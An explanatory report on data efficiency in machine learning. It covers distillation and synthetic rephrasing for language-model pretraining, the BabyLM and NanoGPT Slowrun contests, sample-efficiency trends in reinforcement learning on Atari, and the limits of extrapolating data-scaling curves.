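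Kim and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a trained "teacher". Their teacher was an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, all trained on the same 200 million tokens. They trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the teacher. The student reached a loss of 3.36 nats, close to the ensemble's 3.32 and much better than the 3.57 of the best single model of its size. It therefore kept most of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of the size, and needs correspondingly less compute to run.

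A student can even beat a teacher of the same size. In one test, the teacher's loss was 3.71 nats, and a student trained on equal parts original and generated text reached 3.44. A student trained only on generated text did worse than the teacher, at 4.07.

The generated text contains no information that wasn't in the original corpus, so the improvement must come from using the same information better. One explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much like an ensemble of two. In a later experiment, Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of such students approached a limit of 3.32 nats, almost the same as the 3.31 for an ensemble of ordinary models. This suggests that training on a model's own output and ensembling provide largely the same benefit.

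### Rephrased text from an outside model

Most work on synthetic text uses a much stronger model to write it than the one being trained. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite web documents in the style of Wikipedia. It again used 200 million original tokens and a 300-million-parameter student, and measured the loss on ordinary web text. With 32 rewrites of each document, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41 nats, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much original text. The baseline model was already trained with strong weight decay, so this gain comes on top of the one from weight decay.

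More rewrites would probably not have helped, because the gain had levelled off by 32 rewrites. Arranging the generated text differently raised the limit. Placing all the rewrites of a document one after another, with the original at the end, gave a multiplier of 1.64. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting a generated explanation of how each piece leads to the next gave 1.80. With either arrangement, the model could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting, which seems to explain why the advantage of both grew with the amount of generated text.

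Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger gains. They trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, or 0.8 to 4 billion tokens. A second model rephrased the documents or turned them into other formats, such as questions and answers. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they used reinforcement learning to train the second model to produce text that the main model had not yet learned. They estimate that, compared with repeating the documents, this method was equivalent to having 3.4 to 5.2 times as much original text. At the two larger model sizes, it even beat training on enough original text to avoid repetition.

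The multipliers from the two studies are not comparable. Yu and Xiong calculated theirs from the average score on nine benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Turning documents into questions and answers could raise scores on such tests without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text. Yu and Xiong also report that once their models stopped improving, repeating the data further quickly made them worse. This looks like the overfitting that Kim and colleagues reduced with strong weight decay, so a better-regularized baseline might shrink Yu and Xiong's multiplier.

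### Counting the generator's data

A model that rewrites text can add knowledge from its own training data. Kim and colleagues' generator is a later version of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in their experiment. Yu and Xiong started from a small pretrained OLMo model and used other outside models to judge its output. Their reward for faithfulness discourages the model from adding facts, but its grammar, word choice and emphasis still come from its earlier training.

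This may not matter to a developer who already has access to such a model. A hospital with a small collection of medical records, for example, can benefit from a general model's knowledge of language without collecting more data. But the multiplier doesn't show that the whole process could have started from 200 million tokens. Developers of the largest models may have no stronger generator to use, and any existing generator has learned from much of the same web text.

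Kim and colleagues argue that the gains don't come only from knowledge passed on from a stronger model. When they made the student model five times larger, it benefited more, whereas a more capable student should benefit less if it is only copying a better model. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that increasing the generator from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the trained model's average benchmark score by 2.46 points, while increasing it further to 12 billion added only 0.21. Generators with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters did worse than the one with 1 billion. These results also suggest that the trained model does not mainly absorb the generator's knowledge, since a larger generator should then have helped more.

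These arguments make pure copying unlikely, but they don't show how much text it takes to train a useful generator. Even a small generator has usually been trained on far more than the few hundred million tokens in these experiments, and the Llama model that improved itself had already been trained on trillions. Kim and colleagues say models trained on as little text as theirs can't reliably follow instructions to rephrase a document. A fair test would train the generator only on the restricted corpus, as they did for distillation. They expect rephrasing to work this way with enough data and compute, but say the test is too expensive for them to run.

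### Would the gains hold at trillions of tokens?

The experiments on strong weight decay and ensembles stop at 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B trained on more than 9,000 times as much. The multipliers might still hold at that scale, since the recipes had similar exponents and their best settings changed little when model size and text grew in proportion. The best weight decay stayed near 0.8, and the best number of passes stayed near 16.

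But very different curves can fit the small experiments. The curve for Kim and colleagues' strongly regularized recipe has a floor of 1.9 nats and an exponent of 0.235, and it falls by 0.23 nats when the text doubles from 200 million to 400 million tokens. The curve that Xu and colleagues fitted to a similar recipe falls by the same amount, with a floor of 0.306 and an exponent of 0.125. At a trillion tokens, the first curve predicts a loss of about 2.1 nats and the second about 1.25. The two teams' losses are not strictly comparable, but most of a gap this large comes from the curves' different floors and exponents.

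The choice of curve also changes how much extra text an improvement is equivalent to. At a trillion tokens, lowering the loss by 0.03 nats is equivalent to having 1.9 times as much text on the first curve and 1.3 times as much on the second. At 200 million tokens, it is equivalent to about 1.1 times as much on both. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on the multipliers measured in small experiments, but it matters for predictions about large training runs.

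Compute is a more immediate obstacle. The single model with a multiplier of 2.09 had 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters and made eight passes over the text, so it used about 1,120 times as much compute as a compute-optimal run on the same tokens. An ensemble of five models would need at least five times as much compute as the single model. With 15 trillion tokens, a model of the same proportions would have about 105 trillion parameters. If the compute developers use grows fourfold a year, a 1,120-fold increase would take about five years. Until then, developers could get only part of the gain, by using smaller models and fewer passes.

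Repeating the data a moderate number of times is the method with the best evidence at large scale. It requires neither a huge model nor text generated by another model. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens, with a model of ordinary size for its compute budget. Llama 3 8B's training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 340 times larger. If the paper's formula holds at that scale, four passes over that set would help as much as about 56 trillion tokens of new text.

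## Competitions with a fixed training set

Public contests with a small, fixed training corpus provide a dated record of the gains that better methods can make with the same amount of text, since nobody can win by collecting more data. The two main contests for language models are BabyLM, an annual event that began in 2023, and NanoGPT Slowrun, which Q Labs started in February 2026. Slowrun measures progress better because its rules and test data have stayed the same, but its record covers only a few months.

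### BabyLM

BabyLM entrants train models on roughly as many words as a child hears. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced two tracks with supplied corpora of 10 million and 100 million words. A third track limited only the amount of text, so entrants could choose their own text and add other material, such as images. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the first corpora resembled what children hear or read, and the rest came from other high-quality sources.

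The organizers score all entries on the same tests. Some test grammar by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. Others test how well the model understands a passage.

The first round of the BabyLM Challenge drew more than 30 submissions. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) reports that the winners built on LTG-BERT, an improved version of the masked-word model BERT. Part of their success came from making many passes over the text. The best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which orders the text from easy to hard, but it rarely helped much. Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that a model can learn robust grammatical patterns from a human-scale corpus, though not yet in the way a child plausibly does.

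GPT-BERT won both text-only tracks in 2024. It is trained both to predict the next token and to fill in masked ones, a combination that Xu and colleagues later found useful when data is scarce. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between training compute and average score, so better methods may not explain all the differences between entries.

BabyLM's rounds are not comparable enough to give a trend. The organizers have changed the tests, and for 2026 they introduced new, detoxified corpora, added a multilingual track, and folded the separate tracks for images and interaction into the text tracks. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report by one of that year's entrants, describes limits on both corpus size and the total number of words a model may process, including repeats. A method that relied on hundreds of passes over the corpus could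 therefore win one year and break the rules in another.

Even with identical tests, converting a higher score into a data multiplier would require a curve showing how an older method's score changes with the amount of training data. Retraining the 2023 and 2024 winners under the 2026 rules would at least show whether the newer entries are better. The organizers planned the 2026 workshop for late October (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

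### NanoGPT Slowrun

Slowrun entrants have a simpler goal, which is to get the lowest validation loss from training on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes tracks that allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. A fourth track has almost no compute limit, though in practice Q Labs caps it at 64 processors for a week.

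Q Labs began with a single model of 2.7 billion parameters that used strong weight decay and dropout. It reached a loss of 3.402 nats after 47 minutes of training, which cost about $12. Q Labs announced a data multiplier of 2.4 for this baseline. On March 19, 2026, it claimed a multiplier of 10 for an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total. The ensemble matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

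The rise from 2.4 to 10 overstates the progress made in those weeks, because the two figures seem to use different references. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference curve used for the later figures. The curve comes from Karpathy's nanochat and shows the lowest loss among three model sizes at each amount of text. The loss is 3.37 nats at 400 million tokens, 3.05 at 1 billion and 2.97 at 1.4 billion. On this curve, the original baseline already has a multiplier of 3.9, so the gain by March 19 was about 2.6-fold.

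The table applies the same curve to the main records in the unlimited track and to the later q0 result.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | one strongly regularized model | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| February 27 | ensemble of eight models | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| March 4 | several changes to the architecture | 3.185 | 6.4 |
| March 5 | 1.5 times as much training per model | 3.166 | 6.9 |
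| March 7 | each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| March 19 | repeated layers, more models, larger models and tuning | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| March 31 | 20 models, with a different way of averaging them | 3.024 | 11.0 |
| April 23 | an extra prediction task, a changed optimizer and more models | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | q0 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Ensembling gave the largest gain that can be clearly separated from the others, a factor of 1.35. The architecture changes of early March gave 1.22, and learning from the previous model gave 1.16. Later records combined several changes, so their gains are harder to attribute to each one. The value of each change also depends on the changes made before it. When Mandal and colleagues removed learning from the previous model from a version of q0, that version's multiplier fell from 12.0 to 10.8, a factor of 1.11.

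### How q0 works

The q0 method reduces the compute needed to train an ensemble by collecting many models from a few training runs. Each run consists of short cycles of two passes over the text, and the program saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Within a cycle, the learning rate starts high, which moves the model away from its previous solution, and then falls so that the model settles into a new one. After the first eight cycles, the model learns partly from the text and partly from the probabilities that the last saved copy assigns to every possible next token.

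Averaging works best when the models are accurate but make different mistakes. Mandal and colleagues therefore fit a weight for each copy on about 132,000 tokens held out of training. The weights were often higher for copies that were worse individually but corrected the others' errors.

The q0 method reached a loss of 3.003 with two runs of 128 passes each. A conventional ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 passes, reached 3.048. The q0 method needed only about 56 passes in total to match the ensemble, so much of its advantage is that it needs less compute. Increasing the total from 256 to 960 passes raised the data multiplier only from 12.0 to 12.9.

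### How much of the gain came from compute

The shorter tracks help separate improvements due to better methods from those due to larger budgets. The next table uses records up to early May 2026 and the same reference curve.

| Track | Machine-hours | Best loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 3.332 | 4.4 |
| One hour | 1 | 3.195 | 6.1 |
| Two hours | 2 | 3.144 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 272 | 3.001 | 12.1 |

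In the one-hour track, the multiplier rose from 3.9 to 6.1 in two months, while training time increased only from 47 to 59 minutes, so most of that 1.6-fold gain must come from better methods. The largest single improvements, which included shuffling the text before every pass and adding connections between early and late layers, were only 0.02 to 0.03 nats each. Using 136 times as much compute as the two-hour record, along with further changes in method, gave another factor of 1.6.

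An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process the input. The best 256-pass version of q0 combines 128 copies, though Mandal and colleagues found that 16 copies did almost as well. In *NanoGPT Slowrun*, the Q Labs researcher posting as sdpmas (2026) told a reader who asked about the extra compute that an ensemble "can be distilled to a single model easily." Kim and colleagues had already compressed eight models into one while keeping most of the benefit, but Mandal and colleagues did not test this for q0.

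### Is the reference too weak?

Nanochat took many ideas from an earlier contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. In the *NanoGPT Slowrun* discussion, one reader asked why Q Labs had chosen a reference built for speed. The organizers replied that the speed contest's model also used data more efficiently than the original. That is plausible, since training on fewer tokens is one way to finish sooner. But people designing a method for speed have little reason to use repeated passes over the data or strong regularization.

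In the q0 experiments, one model, without an ensemble, reached 3.802 nats after a single pass over the 100 million tokens and 3.365 after four passes. The reference curve gives these runs multipliers of 2.3 and 4.0. Training a large, well-regularized model for four passes therefore accounts for nearly a third of the headline figure of 12.9, or more than half on a logarithmic scale.

Kim and colleagues measured their smaller multipliers against a tuned standard recipe, so Slowrun's larger multipliers are not evidence that its methods are better. The reference curve is also nearly flat where the latest records fall. If better tuning lowered the whole curve by 0.05 nats, q0's multiplier would drop from 12.9 to 10.4.

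### Repeated selection on one test

Entrants see their validation losses and keep the changes that help, so some changes may suit the particular text in the validation set. The organizers replied that each comparison reveals very little about that set, and they planned to switch to another part of FineWeb or to different text.

Their answer is convincing for the overall gain but less so for the smallest improvements. Mandal and colleagues found that repeated runs usually differed by about 0.001 nats, while several one-hour records beat the previous one by only 0.002 to 0.004. Luck may have contributed to a few of those records, but it can't explain the overall fall from 3.402 to 2.987.

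Benchmarks provide a partial independent check. q0 averaged 66.0% on three tests of science and everyday reasoning, compared with 64.4% for the conventional ensemble. The nanochat models need about 1.6 billion tokens to match q0's score, which gives a multiplier of 16. This figure is imprecise, because a score one percentage point lower or higher would change it to about 13 or 19. Still, this result makes it unlikely that entrants merely adapted their methods to the validation text.

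### Will the methods work on larger corpora?

Q Labs chose 100 million tokens so that people could afford to try unusual methods, and says it is an open question whether those methods help at larger scales. A recent result on synthetic data suggests that some may not. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial patterns, such as correctly nested brackets, before training them on ordinary text. With extra compute for the first stage, this lowered the loss when the model had 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit disappeared by 1 billion.

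A test with Slowrun's amount of data would have made this method look useful, though it is not one of the Slowrun records. Stern and colleagues also reproduced an earlier 5.4% improvement in perplexity from another kind of artificial data. Changing the models' initial parameter values eliminated this improvement, because the change helped the baseline more.

Some Slowrun methods may transfer better. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tests models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 0.33 to 3 billion distinct tokens. A recipe that included rearranging the text into new sequences before each pass, which is similar to Slowrun's shuffling, substantially lowered the best achievable loss. This extends the evidence to a corpus 30 times larger than Slowrun's, but Llama 3 8B's training set is 5,000 times larger than that corpus.

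Compute also limits the most expensive methods. If the models in the 10-fold result were scaled up in proportion to Llama 3 8B's training set, each would have 270 trillion parameters. The April record cost only about $4,000 to train at the baseline's hourly price because the corpus is tiny.

### Comparison with human language learning

Children learn a language from far fewer words than developers now use to train language models. Day-long recordings suggest that a child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Warstadt and colleagues put the total at under 100 million and say that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Slowrun's 100 million tokens are about 70 million words, within the range for a 12-year-old.

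The gap is larger for recent models. Llama 3 8B trained on about 11 trillion words (at 1.4 tokens per word), roughly 110,000 times the 100-million-word limit. If q0's multiplier of 12.9 held at that scale, which nobody has shown, the gap would still be about 8,500-fold.

The comparison is loose because a word count leaves out that children also see, touch and act on the things people are talking about, and get replies to what they say. The count also ignores repetition. The largest q0 experiment processed about 96 billion tokens across its five runs, over a thousand times as many as a child hears, although only 100 million were distinct. BabyLM's limit on total exposure makes its 2026 round closer to the human case in this respect.

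Evolution may have given children a head start. sdpmas argues that it supplied the brain's architecture and learning settings but little specific knowledge, and that written text is too recent to have shaped the brain much. This leaves a large gap between children and models in reading. The argument is less persuasive for speech, which is far older and which evolution may have prepared children to learn.

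Children and language models also end up with different abilities. A 12-year-old can't write software in several programming languages or answer questions about tax law, while a language model lacks much of a child's practical understanding of the physical world. BabyLM's best entries did well on grammar after 100 million words or fewer, so much of the extra text that language models train on probably goes toward knowledge and skills that children don't have. A fair human benchmark would therefore have to fix the abilities being compared as well as the number of words.

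## Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Training gradually makes the agent favor the actions that lead to the most reward in the long run. The training data are the agent's interactions with its environment. The agent's own actions determine what it sees next, so a better algorithm can reduce the amount of data needed by collecting more useful experience as well as by learning more from each step.

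Reinforcement learning papers often include training curves that plot score against the number of interactions. These curves show how much data each algorithm needed to reach a given score, without a fitted scaling formula or a conversion from compute.

### Doubling times from published curves

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used such curves to track progress on three kinds of task: playing 57 Atari video games, controlling simulated robots given their exact state (such as joint positions), and similar control tasks in which the agent sees only images.

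To find the curves, Dorner started with papers he knew, searched Google Scholar for papers citing each benchmark, and followed their references until no new results turned up. For each algorithm, he recorded the number of interactions at which its curve first reached a chosen score. Sample efficiency is one divided by that number, so it doubles when an algorithm needs half as many interactions.

Dorner then recorded the lowest number achieved by the date of each paper. If three successive papers needed 100, 120 and 50 million frames of a game, the recorded values would be 100, 100 and 50 million. He fitted an exponential trend to all the recorded values, including those from dates without improvement, so the trend reflects periods of stagnation.

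| Task | Agent's input | Doubling time, lower target score | Doubling time, higher target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | images | 10.8 months | 17.8 months |
| Walker2D | state | 14.6 months | 10.9 months |
| HalfCheetah | state | 8.8 months | 7.3 months |
| Humanoid | state | 6.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Hopper | state | 24 months | 8.0 months |
| Ant | state | 16.4 months | 11.6 months |
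| Walker Walk | images | 4.5 months | 3.8 months |
| Cheetah Run | images | 3.7 months | 9.2 months |
| Ball in Cup Catch | images | 4.0 months | 3.8 months |
| Finger Spin | images | 4.0 months | 4.3 months |

The doubling time for sample efficiency averaged about 11 months for control from exact states and 5 months for control from images. At 11 months, the data requirement falls by a factor of about 2.1 each year, which is similar to the uncertain estimates for language models. At 5 months, it falls by a factor of more than five.

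The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the target score. The easier Atari target is the score of DQN, the 2015 agent that first reached human level on many of these games, and the harder one is the score of C51, a stronger agent from 2017. Progress looks slower with the harder target on Atari, but faster with the harder target on all five state-based tasks. If better algorithms only shifted the whole curve sideways, the doubling time would be the same at every score. However, these differences don't prove that the slopes changed, because the record for a harder target starts later and covers different papers.

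Some of the estimates also depend on very few improvements. The best result for the C51 target improved only once in three years. Fitting only the dates on which the record improved gives a doubling time of 1.2 months for this target. A fit that treats time as continuous up to August 2020 gives 42.6 months. For the DQN target, the same two methods give 8.2 and 12.2 months.

The image-based control tasks had the fastest trends but the shortest record, since that benchmark dates only from 2018. Dorner notes that if the Walker Walk trend continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single interaction within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

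### What drove the improvement

Most of the gains came from algorithms that store past interactions in a replay buffer and train on each one several times. Dorner highlights two refinements that helped in more than one domain. One is a second network that corrects the agent's tendency to overestimate the value of the action it rates highest. The other is better exploration, for instance by adding noise to the network's parameters so that the agent tries more varied actions.

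Learned models of the environment also improved sample efficiency, mainly in control tasks. An agent with such a model can predict the results of actions it hasn't taken and train on those predictions. Agents that see only images benefited from extra training objectives, such as compressing and reconstructing each image, which taught them to recognize what was on the screen before they had received much reward.

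Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress in Atari scores came from more training data and half from better algorithms and more compute. From 2015 to 2020, the most ambitious projects increased their training data 450-fold, from 200 million to 90 billion frames per game, or from 39 days of play at normal speed to about 48 years. (Dorner's paper prints "hours" instead of "days".) The best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any amount of data and every 23 months when they used 200 million frames.

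He did not rerun any of the algorithms, which could bias the trends because early researchers mostly cared about the final score and may have chosen settings that used more data than necessary. For example, Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines several improvements to DQN, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on a smaller set of games when later researchers retuned it for scarce data.

### Two hours of Atari

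The Atari 100k benchmark, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action normally lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. The professional tester who set the human scores had practiced each game for about two hours.

Researchers convert each game's score into a human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

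Random play therefore scores 0% and the human tester 100%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compiled the table's results in *EfficientZero V2*, which also introduced the last agent listed.

| Agent | Year | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% | 2 |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% | 7 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 195% | 109% | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% | 12 |
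| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | 15 |

SimPLe learns a model of each game to predict what will happen. SPR doesn't plan with a model, but its network learns to predict its own future internal representations. EfficientZero combines a similar objective with a learned model and a search through possible sequences of actions. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), the paper that introduced EfficientZero, gives slightly different scores, a mean of 190% and a median of 116%. By either set of scores, it was the first agent to exceed human performance in both mean and median after two hours of play.

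A few games dominate the mean. EfficientZero V2 scored 400 points in Breakout, compared with 30.5 for the human. That is a normalized score of 1,383%, which contributes 53 percentage points to the 243% average. In Private Eye, a game with few rewards, it reached 0.1% of human level. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that beat the human score in all 57 games of the full suite, but the agent needed 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play.

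More recent agents have not clearly extended the series. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71% for an agent that learns a model of the game. These scores are higher than the 125% and 49% of DreamerV3, a well-known agent of the same type, but well below those of EfficientZero V2. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the best agent, but excludes it from its comparison because EfficientZero V2 searches ahead before every action.

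### From scores to data saved

These scores don't give a data multiplier, because every agent had the same amount of data. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) found that their agent, BBF, reached roughly the same level after two hours of play as DQN did after 256 hours, which gives a multiplier of about 128. They also say that BBF matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data. Both figures can be true if DQN had almost stopped improving after 256 hours.

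DQN's *Nature* paper appeared in February 2015 and BBF in May 2023. A multiplier of 128 to 500 over that period implies that sample efficiency doubled every 11 to 14 months, which is within Dorner's range for Atari. The agreement is encouraging, although the sets of games and testing rules differ. If retuning DQN for scarce data had helped as much as it helped Rainbow, the multiplier would be 13 to 50 and the doubling time 18 to 27 months.

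BBF's gain in sample efficiency is much smaller against a stronger baseline. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF for longer, with fewer updates per interaction, it matched DQN's final score in fewer than 200,000 actions, at least 250 times fewer than DQN had used. But it needed a million actions to match Rainbow's score after 20 million, which is 20 times fewer.

Some advantages measured at 100,000 actions also disappear with more data. SR-SPR, a version of SPR that periodically resets parts of its network, was clearly better than SPR at first, but its lead had faded by a million actions. Wang and colleagues likewise report that the gap between EfficientZero V2 and other agents narrows as data increases. These improvements help more when data is scarce, so a multiplier measured at two hours of play can greatly overstate the data saved in a long training run.

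### More compute per interaction

Newer agents do much more computation per interaction. DQN updates its network once every four actions, whereas BBF makes eight updates per action, or 32 times as many. BBF's network is also far larger, with 15 layers instead of the usual three convolutional layers.

Researchers often summarize Atari results with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. BBF's published score is 1.045 with eight updates per action, where 1 is human level. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) ran BBF with two updates per action and got 0.84. By this measure, BBF needs the extra updates to reach human level but achieves most of its score without them.

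Making use of the additional compute requires better methods. At every number of updates that Schwarzer and colleagues tested, BBF scored about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR, the agent it was built on. Each update takes more compute because BBF's network is larger, but BBF roughly doubled SR-SPR's best score with nearly the same total compute. It took 10 hours on half of an Nvidia A100 processor, while SR-SPR took about 24 hours on a quarter of one. IRIS, an agent with a learned model of the game, took a week on half an A100 and scored lower than BBF.

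Feigenbaum and colleagues found that making BBF's network five times wider lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.72, even though training took 14 times as much compute. They then trained five networks of the original size as an ensemble and averaged their estimates of each action's value. This raised the score to 0.96 and used about 8 times as much compute as a single BBF agent. The gain is modest, since the ensemble beat the single agent in only 15 of the 26 games.

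BBF also relies on weight decay, as do language models that train repeatedly on a small corpus. Weight decay helps more as the number of updates per action increases.

### Tuning to the benchmark

Tuning explains some of the early progress on Atari 100k. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) compared SimPLe with a retuned version of the older Rainbow agent. After 100,000 interactions, the retuned Rainbow had a median score of 20.4%, compared with 10.2% for SimPLe. Much of SimPLe's apparent advance over earlier agents therefore came from comparing it with a weak baseline. The main change to Rainbow was to update its network more often, which also takes more compute, so the effects of tuning and extra compute are hard to separate.

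Researchers sometimes adjust an agent for a single game. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road, which an agent acting at random almost never does, so *DyMoDreamer* used a special exploration setting for that game. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in Freeway, and a similar small adjustment could raise its average score without making it a better learner in general.

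BBF's gains do not seem to come mainly from tuning to the 26 benchmark games. Schwarzer and colleagues removed its components one at a time and tested the resulting agents on 29 other Atari games, where the components generally helped even more. BBF scored lower on the new games, but so did DQN, whose developers had not used the benchmark. The test doesn't rule out tuning to Atari games in general.

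Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 outside Atari on 20 robot-control tasks in which the agent sees only images, with 100,000 or 200,000 interactions per task. It scored an average of 726 out of 1,000, compared with 499 for DreamerV3. The experiment used only three runs per task, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the method is useful beyond Atari games.

### What counts as data for a language model?

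Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models already trained on text. In the usual setup for mathematics, the model receives a problem as a prompt and writes several answers. A program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. For software tasks, the environment may be a computer where the model can edit files and run tests.

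The amount of data could mean the number of distinct prompts, environments, sampled answers or generated tokens, and these counts can differ enormously. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each, so one pass over the problems produces about 830,000 answers. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer, it could generate up to about 12 billion tokens.

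A prompt's usefulness also changes during training. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Khatri and colleagues dropped such prompts from each update and permanently removed problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The supply of useful prompts therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset, and a problem that is too hard at first may become useful as the model improves.

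How a batch is divided between prompts and answers seems to matter little, at least within a moderate range. Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of answers in each batch fixed and varied the number per prompt from 8 to 32, and the resulting curves were almost the same. This suggests that the total number of answers is a better measure of data than the number of prompts, though they did not vary the size of the whole prompt set.

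### Measured curves for language models

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to measure how performance grows during this kind of training. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training and recorded the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that were correct. An S-shaped curve fits the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

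R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. These letters have different meanings from those in the Chinchilla formula.

The horizontal axis is compute, and additional compute means more passes over the same prompts, so the curve can't show how performance would change with a larger prompt set. Compute is also only an indirect measure of the number of sampled answers. One improvement made the curve steeper by letting the model write new answers while it was still being trained on earlier ones, which wasted less processor time. The steeper curve doesn't show that the model learned more from each answer.

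Some changes to the recipe raised A, the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. Calculating the model's final output scores with higher numerical precision increased A from 0.52 to 0.61, with an error margin of about 0.02. Other changes, such as scaling rewards differently, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

The benefit of each change depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Most of these versions had nearly the same ceiling, including the one with lower precision. Replacing ScaleRL's loss function with an older one reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint and ceiling were the same, the version with the older loss function would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the possible gain.

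Earlier training also makes a large difference to reinforcement learning, as it does to supervised fine-tuning. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Both models used the same recipe, so the reduction in compute did not come from a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Training on a single problem

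A few studies, including *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), investigate training on a single example. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects and skills worked better than individual natural ones. According to the paper, this approach outperformed training on larger datasets across various reasoning benchmarks.

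Training on a single problem instead of the usual thousands does not give a meaningful data multiplier in the thousands. The model can write many different answers to the same problem and receives a reward for each. It also brings a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training on text. A single problem can hardly teach it biology, so training more likely helps it use what it already knows. Selecting the problem may also require information from many others, which the count of one leaves out.

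### Is the curve shifting over time?

These studies include no series for language models comparable to Dorner's. The closest substitute is Khatri and colleagues' comparison of ScaleRL with recipes from DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61, and used compute most efficiently. The choice of recipe therefore matters, but all the recipes date from about the same period, and the comparison doesn't measure how many prompts or answers each one needs to reach a given score. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) also studies the best use of compute, in this case for sampling answers.

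To measure changes in sample efficiency directly, researchers could train the same pretrained model on the same prompts using recipes from successive years, and count the sampled answers each recipe needs to reach a fixed pass rate. Repeating the test with prompt sets of different sizes would show whether newer recipes also need fewer distinct problems.

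## How reliably a curve can be extrapolated

Developers measure data curves on small training runs to estimate how much data a larger run will need. If a run with D₀ tokens reaches a loss of L₀, the formula gives the amount needed for a lower target:

D_target = D₀ × ((L₀ − E) / (L_target − E))^(1/β)

Extrapolation works fairly well when the target loss is close to losses the developer has already measured and well above the floor E. Farther out, small errors in E and the exponent β lead to large errors in the estimate of how much data is needed.

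### From small runs to a prediction

A developer first chooses several amounts of training data, each the same multiple of the one before, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 million tokens. The curve has three constants and can usually fit any three runs exactly, so checking its shape takes at least four. Every run has to use the same rule for choosing model size, because a curve for a fixed model size levels off at a higher loss than a compute-optimal one.

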